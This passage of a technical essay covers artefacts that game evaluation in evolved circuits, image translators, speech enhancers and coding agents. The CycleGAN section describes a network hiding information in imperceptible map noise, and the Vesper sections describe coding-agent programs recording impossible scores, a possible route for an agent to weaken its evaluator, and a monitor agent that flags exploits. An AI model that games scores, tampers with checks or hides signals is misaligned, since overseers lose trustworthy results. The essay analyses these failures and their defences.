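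A bigger puzzle was that the circuit seemed to be inactive while it measured. According to its logic diagram, all but one of its feedback loops would settle within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and the output showed that the remaining loop was static too. Power consumption, which in this type of chip depends on how fast the internal voltages change, also dropped to its resting level during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell routed signals from each loop to an outside pin and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to look for pulses too brief to see from outside, but found none.

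Such probing can mislead because a new connection also loads the circuit. Some probes changed or stopped the circuit's behaviour, just as the oscilloscope had changed Layzell's NOT gate, so the researchers relied only on measurements made while it still worked.

They also simulated the circuit with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. The timing must therefore depend on some physical property of the original chip that both copies lacked. Their best guess was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. The simulation did help explain the unconnected cells, which lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical. Changing the delays of those signals in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

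Thompson and Layzell also examined the first ancestor that responded to the input's frequency at all. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower one. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an unused cell input. Later generations turned the two oscillations into a steady high or low output. The same method could help with the locked networks if somebody had stored their ancestors, because it might be easier to see what made the lock possible in a network where it had only just appeared.

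Thompson and Layzell list further tools, such as picking up a chip's radio emissions with a tuned receiver and comparing the slightly different circuits in the final population. They mainly wanted to know whether an evolved circuit would keep working after its brief test. They could tell, without understanding this circuit's timing, that a fault building up over hours was very unlikely, because each high half-cycle of the input returns the logic to the same fixed state.

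### Why a failed transfer does not prove an artefact

The tone discriminator also responded sensibly to frequencies not used during evolution. Thompson found that at 31°C the output stayed low for every tone he tried below 1.6 kHz and high for every tone above 4.5 kHz. For tones in between, it switched rapidly, spending more time high as the frequency rose.

Warming the chip to 43°C with a light bulb raised these limits, and cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows lowered them. At both temperatures the output flickered briefly for one of the two original tones. The output was perfect over the range of about 10 degrees that the laboratory had gone through during the run. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures, which makes a gradual shift sound like a sudden failure.

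When Thompson loaded the circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

A transfer test would therefore have given the wrong result for both the tone discriminator and the locked network. The discriminator failed the test even though it had the intended ability. A locked network would pass because it is only a table of weights, and any computer that runs the same simulation will reproduce the lock. Moving a design shows what it depends on, not whether it has the intended ability. Testing it with single pulses and new frequencies on the original chip could settle that.

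An odd design is equally weak evidence of an artefact. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved solution that seemed far too small for its task. The researchers suspected a scoring error, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It relied partly on implicit conditions in the software that ran it.

### What each check catches and misses

The table sets the common checks against the artefacts described so far:

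| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Silent input | Oscillation or interference that continues without the tone | An oscillation that only the tone can start |
| Amplitude sweep | A locked oscillator, whose output barely depends on the size of the input | A converter that works only for steady tones |
| Two tones at once | A lock onto one of them, or strong distortion | Slow faults, such as leaking charge |
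| Longer run | Gates that only store charge, and the radio's wandering frequency | A stable lock |
| Second instrument | Aliased oscillators and irregular pulses | The NOT gate that needed the oscilloscope, and any weakness the instruments share |
| Moved hardware | Dependence on a nearby computer, a faulty wire or a particular chip | Flaws in the scoring formula |
| Held-out tests | Organisms adapted to the test inputs, and networks that ate every second object | Cache policies that kept every token, which also did well on the full benchmark |
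| Theoretical limit | Swimmers that gained energy from nowhere | False gains that stay below the limit |
| Reading the design | The cache policies' missing characters | Weights or circuits that nobody can interpret |

The first three checks need only a few simulations of one network. They are also the most relevant to a lock, for reasons that follow from Adler's equation.

A theoretical limit is easy to apply, but it has to be the right one. For the slower Dresden network, the first-order formula predicts 27.5 dB. A locked network that measured 40 dB would have stood out, but one that measured 25 dB would have looked ordinary. Mayr and Schüffny used too low a limit for their repaired networks, and the apparent success should have made them check it.

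### Hidden signals in translated images

The same kinds of checks also work on neural networks trained by gradient descent, which changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that improves the score. In an early example, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. The score rewarded realistic maps and final photographs that matched the originals.

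The reconstruction matched the original too closely. One reconstructed photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the intermediate map showed the roof as plain grey. A map leaves out such details, so the second network should not have been able to restore them.

Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the maps and found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for anyone to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Noise that varied more smoothly across the image had much less effect, so most of the information had to be in the finest details. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards such details, also destroyed the reconstruction.

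Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, encountered the same problem when they generated artificial microscope images of cell nuclei from drawn outlines. In one case the second network restored almost all the outlines from an image with a single visible nucleus. They filtered out the upper half of the image's frequencies before the reconstruction step. Software trained on the resulting images then scored 5.4 percentage points higher at finding real nuclei, on a measure that combines missed and false detections.

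### Speech that scores higher without sounding better

Speech enhancement software removes noise from recordings. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often rely on formulas or neural networks that predict how listeners would rate a recording. One of these, PESQ, compares the processed speech with a clean original and gives a rating whose maximum is below 5.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained an enhancer purely to raise its PESQ rating. The average rose from 1.97 for the noisy recordings to 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. Ten audio experts rated the result worse than the untreated noise, probably because of high-pitched sounds that the enhancer had added. POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, also exposed the problem, with a fall from 3.11 to 1.46. A speech recogniser would not have done so, since its error rate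 hardly changed, from 8.3 to 8.5 percent.

In a second experiment they rewarded the enhancer for distorting the signal as well as for raising PESQ. It produced a loud click at the start of each recording, which was plainly visible in a plot of frequency against time. They then added only a click to each noisy recording, by replacing its first sample with one large number. This raised PESQ to 3.46, fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time.

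The trick works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings by their total power. The click dominates that total, so PESQ sets the wrong level for everything after it and underestimates the noise. The click itself doesn't lower the score because the analysis applies a Hann window, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

Few developers would train on PESQ alone, but giving it even a modest share of the training score can do harm. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of one enhancer on familiar types of recording. PESQ rose from 2.91 without a PESQ term in training to 3.73 with the largest one. Twelve expert listeners preferred the version trained without PESQ overall and liked the version with the highest PESQ score least. Three popular combined measures would not have revealed the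 problem, because PESQ is one of their components and accounted for 59, 69 and 91 percent of their variation.

Separate predictors can also fail together. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) added a faint signal to the output of seven enhancers and adjusted it to raise four predicted ratings at once. All four rose for every enhancer, one of them by between 1.0 and 2.1 points on a five-point scale. A fifth predictor, left out of the adjustment, moved by no more than 0.03. Eleven listeners heard output from two of the enhancers and noticed no improvement from the added signal. The listening test was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 8.5 points out of 100 between those two enhancers, and its results put any effect of the signal at no more than about half that.

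Held-out predictors thus give a useful warning, and here the held-out predictor agreed with the listeners. The *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026), from a Mitsubishi Electric laboratory, shows that the problem also occurs in real competitions. The team became suspicious when several entries had unusually high ratings from a predictor called DNSMOS. They then attacked their own entry with a barely perceptible change and obtained leading but "perceptually meaningless" ratings.

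Combining measures sometimes helps. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on DNSMOS alone made speech sound worse than no further training, while listeners preferred a version trained on DNSMOS, a second predictor and the accuracy of a speech recogniser together. This result may differ from Ochiai's because the search was weaker. Berdoz and colleagues trained one enhancer to do well on many recordings, whereas Ochiai and colleagues used the predictors' gradients to adjust every recording separately, which leaves much more room for an artefact.

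An artefact can also distort estimates of how easily a predictor is fooled. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small networks to make slight changes to speech that raise its predicted rating. They counted a success if the rating rose clearly while at least one independent measure got worse. The changed speech passed through a codec, a program that compresses speech and restores it, and the codec alone could shift the rating. One specially hardened predictor seemed to be fooled 31 percent of the time when the changed speech was compared with the raw recordings, but 8 percent when it was compared with recordings that had only gone through the codec. Those codec-only recordings are the control here, as the spectrum without an input was in Dresden.

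The attack's success also depended on chance. Five attacking networks that differed only in their random starting values fooled the same predictor on 0 to 38 percent of recordings. Someone who had trained only the least successful network would have concluded that the predictor was safe.

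## Changing the score or the test so that the artefact stops paying

When a winning design turns out to be an artefact, the engineer has to change the set-up as well as discard the design, because the next run may well find the same artefact, as all 20 Dresden runs did. The engineer can penalise the artefact in the score, vary the test conditions, check each output before scoring it, or keep suspicious candidates from breeding.

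### Penalising the artefact's signature

The change that takes the least computation is an extra term in the score, which usually needs no further simulations. For example, Mayr and Schüffny added a reward for separate firing rates, and Thompson chose two constants so that circuits could not score by copying their input. Thompson had measured the cause of the artefact and could cancel it. Mayr and Schüffny only rewarded a trait that they expected locked networks to lack, so a locked network with separate firing rates would still have scored well.

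The evidence for Mayr and Schüffny's term is that the search produced working converters after they added it. This does not show whether the term prevents other artefacts. It would not penalise distortion, for example.

An extra term also needs a weight, and sometimes no weight is right. Suppose the score is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) plus w times the separation of the firing rates, and the search has found these three invented networks:

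| Network | SNR | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 40 dB | 0.1 |
| Sound | 20 dB | 0.4 |
| Noisy, with very different rates | 10 dB | 0.6 |

The locked network scores highest when w is below 60, and the noisy one scores highest when w is above 60. At exactly 60 those two tie at 46, while the sound network scores 44. The sound network, which is the one the engineer wants, does not score highest at any value of w.

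Multi-objective search doesn't need the weight because it keeps the measures separate. It ranks one design below a second only if the second is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of the three networks beats another by this rule, so the search keeps all three and the engineer chooses among them at the end. *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits* (2010) lists two earlier projects that used multi-objective search to design amplifiers and filters.

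This method keeps the sound network in the population but doesn't remove the locked one, so somebody still has to recognise the artefact. Selection also weakens as the number of measures grows. Among 300 random designs scored on two unrelated measures, about 6 have no rival that beats them on both. With five unrelated measures, about 84 have no rival that beats them on all five.

### The operational envelope

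An experimenter can vary the test knowing only what an artefact might depend on, without knowing how it works. Thompson's tone discriminator was sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe how Thompson then drew up an "operational envelope", the set of conditions under which a circuit should keep working. It covered temperature, supply voltage, differences between chips, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Thompson took the final population of the earlier experiment and evolved it further on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Whitley and colleagues report that Thompson called this set-up the Evolvatron.

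Testing both extremes of all seven conditions in every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 tests per circuit. The original tone experiment needed about two weeks of testing at five seconds per circuit, so 128 tests per circuit would have taken about five years on one chip. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) argue in *Mixtrinsic Evolution* that testing every candidate over a complete range of conditions is practical only in simple cases. Using five chips takes less time but samples only a few of the combinations.

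How the program combines the results also matters. According to Stoica and colleagues, an engineer named Horrocks was the first to evolve circuits under many manufacturing variations, using the average result as the score. An average can hide a failure on one chip. For example, a circuit that scores 100 on four chips and 0 on the fifth averages 80, which beats a circuit that scores 75 on all five. If the design has to work on every chip, the lowest result is a better score, although one unlucky measurement can then eliminate a good circuit.

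An approach that needs less testing is to evolve circuits under normal conditions and test only the final ones at the extremes. Most of the logic circuits that Stoica and colleagues evolved with partial testing also worked with the supply voltage 10 percent higher or lower and at temperatures from −20 to 200°C. Another approach is to use different circuits at different temperatures instead of a single robust one. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate, evolved for 27°C, whose output error grew as the temperature rose to 180°C. The researchers then evolved a second gate for 180°C. A device could switch between such circuits as its temperature changes.

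### Randomising the simulator's mistakes

In a simulation, the designer should also vary the simulator's errors. Nick Jakobi, who worked on evolved robot controllers at Sussex in the 1990s, proposed modelling the few features of the world that the robot needs for its task and randomising everything else from trial to trial. If the friction of the simulated floor changes with every trial, for example, a controller that relies on one false value will usually do badly. The simulator can then be crude, but the designer has to decide in advance what a solution may rely on.

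A more conventional method is to measure the real noise and copy it. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues did this in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* for a small wheeled robot with a poor camera. They evolved control circuits on a real transistor chip, used the circuits to steer a simulated robot, and matched the noise in the simulated motors and distance sensors to measurements of the real ones. The controllers also worked in the real robot. In a separate experiment, Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits that had to work in several areas of the chip, a small version of Thompson's envelope.

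Changing the tests at random does not always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley describe attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only some of the 64 possible inputs as tests. Drawing a new random set of tests in every generation did not produce a circuit that worked for all 64 inputs. Gordon and Bentley suggest that evolution retained little from earlier tests in this problem. A circuit that improves on the current inputs may get worse on earlier ones, and the current score does not measure that loss. A fixed set of chips avoids this if every circuit has to work on all of them in each generation.

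### Scoring in both simulation and hardware

Circuits evolved in a simulator often fail in hardware. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits evolved by John Koza and colleagues that could not be built because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Circuits evolved in hardware can also fail in a simulator, as with the Sussex oscillators.

Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen introduced mixtrinsic evolution, which uses both simulation and hardware tests in one run. In the combined version, the program tests every candidate both ways and averages the two scores. In the complementary version, it randomly assigns each candidate to one test or the other, so a family of designs that works in only one will eventually score badly in the other.

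The task was to evolve an AND gate on a chip of reconfigurable transistors, with 30 candidates and 30 generations per run. About 20 runs used only simulation. The circuit with the highest simulated score did not work on the chip, but one with a lower score did. About 20 more runs used only hardware, and Stoica and colleagues show one resulting circuit that failed in simulation. They then did five runs of each mixtrinsic version. In all of these runs, they tested the best six circuits of the last generation in simulation and on the chip, and the responses were similar.

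This evidence is encouraging but limited. Stoica and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 or so ordinary runs produced circuits that failed to transfer, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An AND gate is also a very small circuit. The combined version needs 900 simulations and 900 hardware tests per run, while the complementary version needs about 450 of each.

In preliminary experiments, Stoica and colleagues also reversed the aim by dividing the hardware score by the simulated score. This rewarded circuits that worked on the chip but failed in the simulator, and the search found some. Others could use the same method to find out what a simulator leaves out.

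Mixtrinsic evolution removes only those artefacts that work in one setting and fail in the other. It would not have removed Sims's towers, because they would fall over in a real laboratory too. It might have removed the Dresden lock if the lock depended on a simulation error at the end of each time step. The method was later extended to mixtures of software models, so Mayr and Schüffny could have scored each network at two or three time-step lengths without building any hardware.

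### Why the random test tone did not help

Mayr and Schüffny varied the tone's frequency, but an oscillator locked to the tone follows the change. Random variation works against a solution that depends on a fixed value, such as a particular temperature or a familiar set of inputs, but not against one that can sense the new value and adjust.

Varying the tone's amplitude instead, with the same formula, might have favoured locked networks even more, because a weaker tone lowers a working converter's SNR but may hardly affect a locked oscillator's. Varying the amplitude helps only if the score also requires the output to grow and shrink with the input.

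Jakobi's rule suggests testing with an irregular signal or several tones at once. A converter for speech must not rely on its input being a single sine wave, the one property that all the Dresden tests shared. These other signals give an oscillator no single rhythm to follow. The SNR formula does not work for them, so the score would have to compare the output with the input directly, as the later Dresden converter's least-squares calculation did. That comparison would have taken more work to set up, but it would measure transmission instead of inferring it from the SNR.

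### Checking the output and protecting the evaluator

Some false scores come from output that should never have received a score. The cache-eviction experiment therefore rejected any policy that did not keep exactly the budgeted number of tokens. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports a more extreme case from Vesper, a system in which coding agents (language models that can read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes) write the candidate programs. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1 so as to maximise the sum of their radii. The best earlier result by a person was 2.634, but Vesper recorded scores above 10 billion in some runs.

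A short calculation shows that such scores are impossible. The circles cannot cover more than the square's area of 1, so the sum of πr² is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 when they reported these runs. This filter is easy to apply, but it would miss a false score of 2.7, which would look like a major discovery.

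A stricter evaluator would accept only 26 positions and radii, check each circle and add up the radii itself. It could still miss invalid circles if it rejects two circles only when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. If a position is "not a number", the special value that computers use for undefined results, this comparison is always false, so the evaluator does not reject the circle, however large it is. Accepting circles only if the distance is at least the sum of the radii prevents this. Ishibashi and colleagues do not describe how their programs reached 10 billion, so this is only one possible explanation.

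Checks of this kind are useless if a candidate can change them. Each Vesper agent works in its own copy of the project, so agents don't overwrite one another's files. But the original project contains the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, and each new copy is made from a parent's version. If the official score came from the evaluation code in that copy, an agent could weaken the evaluator and pass the change on to its descendants. It is safer to store the evaluator and any correct answers where candidates cannot write, run each candidate as a separate process, and accept only plain data from it.

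These precautions take little computing time, and they work whether the exploit is deliberate or accidental. They would not have stopped the Dresden artefact, because a locked network produces output in the correct form and does not interfere with the scoring code.

### Keeping suspicious candidates from breeding

Vesper can also use a second agent to look for exploits that the evaluator misses. After a program is scored, this agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs cannot become parents. Without this exclusion, a single program with an absurdly high score would supply most of the parents in its subpopulation, because each subpopulation holds at most five programs and takes 70 percent of its parents from the top fifth.

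Ishibashi and colleagues compared runs with and without the second agent, using a larger and a smaller model to write the programs. In half of the runs, the writing agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. Each row of the table summarises two runs with the same token budget. For runs without the second agent, the best score excludes anything above 3.

| Writing model | Database | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Best score |
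|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Larger | Yes | No | 742 | | 2.63599 |
| Larger | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Larger | No | No | 452 | | 2.63599 |
| Smaller | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| Smaller | Yes | No | 90 | | 2.63598 |
| Smaller | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Smaller | No | No | 110 | | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the larger model's results. Detection removed the absurd scores, but the best valid score was no better than with the simple limit of 3. The second agent tied once and lost three times. With the larger model, it also reduced the number of programs by about a quarter, because reading them used part of the budget.

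The losses are not good evidence that detection does harm either. With the smaller model and the database, the best score was 0.024 lower with detection, even though the second agent flagged nothing and the runs produced almost as many programs as those without detection. That difference must be mostly chance, and it is larger than any difference between the larger model's results. The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit, because the larger model reached the level of the best known solutions after about a tenth of the budget, perhaps before any exploit had spread.

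Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rates for the second agent. It uses the smaller model, so it may miss subtle exploits written by the larger one. If a run contained 26 exploits and the agent had a 95 percent chance of catching each, it would have a 74 percent chance of missing at least one. Selection would then favour any exploit it missed, as happened with Ofria's organisms.

The opposite error is to flag a legitimate program because it looks strange. The second agent flagged none of the roughly 375 programs written by the smaller model, which suggests that false alarms are rare for ordinary code. The larger model may write more unusual programs, and those are the ones most worth keeping. Running the flagged programs through a strict evaluator would show how many had exploited an artefact.

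### Constraints and unconventional designs

Other remedies can also exclude good designs. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, argue that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution can find useful ones among them. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, an earlier paper by Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, gives an example. Designers normally make the parts of a digital circuit change state together, on the ticks of a clock, because this makes the circuit easier to analyse. Evolution does not need this constraint, and without it the search found a controller that kept a real robot away from walls using only a tiny memory and a few other components. Requiring every circuit to look familiar would have excluded this controller along with any artefacts.

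Restrictions can also make the search harder. Gordon and Bentley report Thompson's argument that evolution can take only big steps when it works with large, ready-made building blocks, so that in the extreme case it is no better than random search.

The best way to prevent such solutions is to restrict how a circuit behaves under test instead of how it is built. Thompson and Layzell repeated the tone experiment with an operational envelope and supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit did not have to use. The evolved circuit used the clock and behaved the same way in a digital simulation as on the chip, but it contained many brief signals that are unusual in a human design. The demanding test had produced a circuit that was both robust and unconventional, although this is a single example.

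Some restrictions on construction are worthwhile too. Stoica and colleagues allowed inputs to connect only to transistor terminals that draw almost no current, which ruled out gates that could not drive one another and shortened the search almost tenfold. The search still found a new NAND/NOR gate that was more compact than separate NAND and NOR gates with a switch between them.

How much to restrict a design depends on where it will be used. A circuit for mass production has to work on every chip, so an envelope that covers many chips is justified. But Gordon and Bentley describe filters for mobile phones that evolution tunes individually to correct small manufacturing differences. Manufacturers can then use cheaper components and keep chips they would otherwise reject. Each setting only has to work on its own chip, and requiring it to work on others would eliminate the adjustments that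 make it useful.
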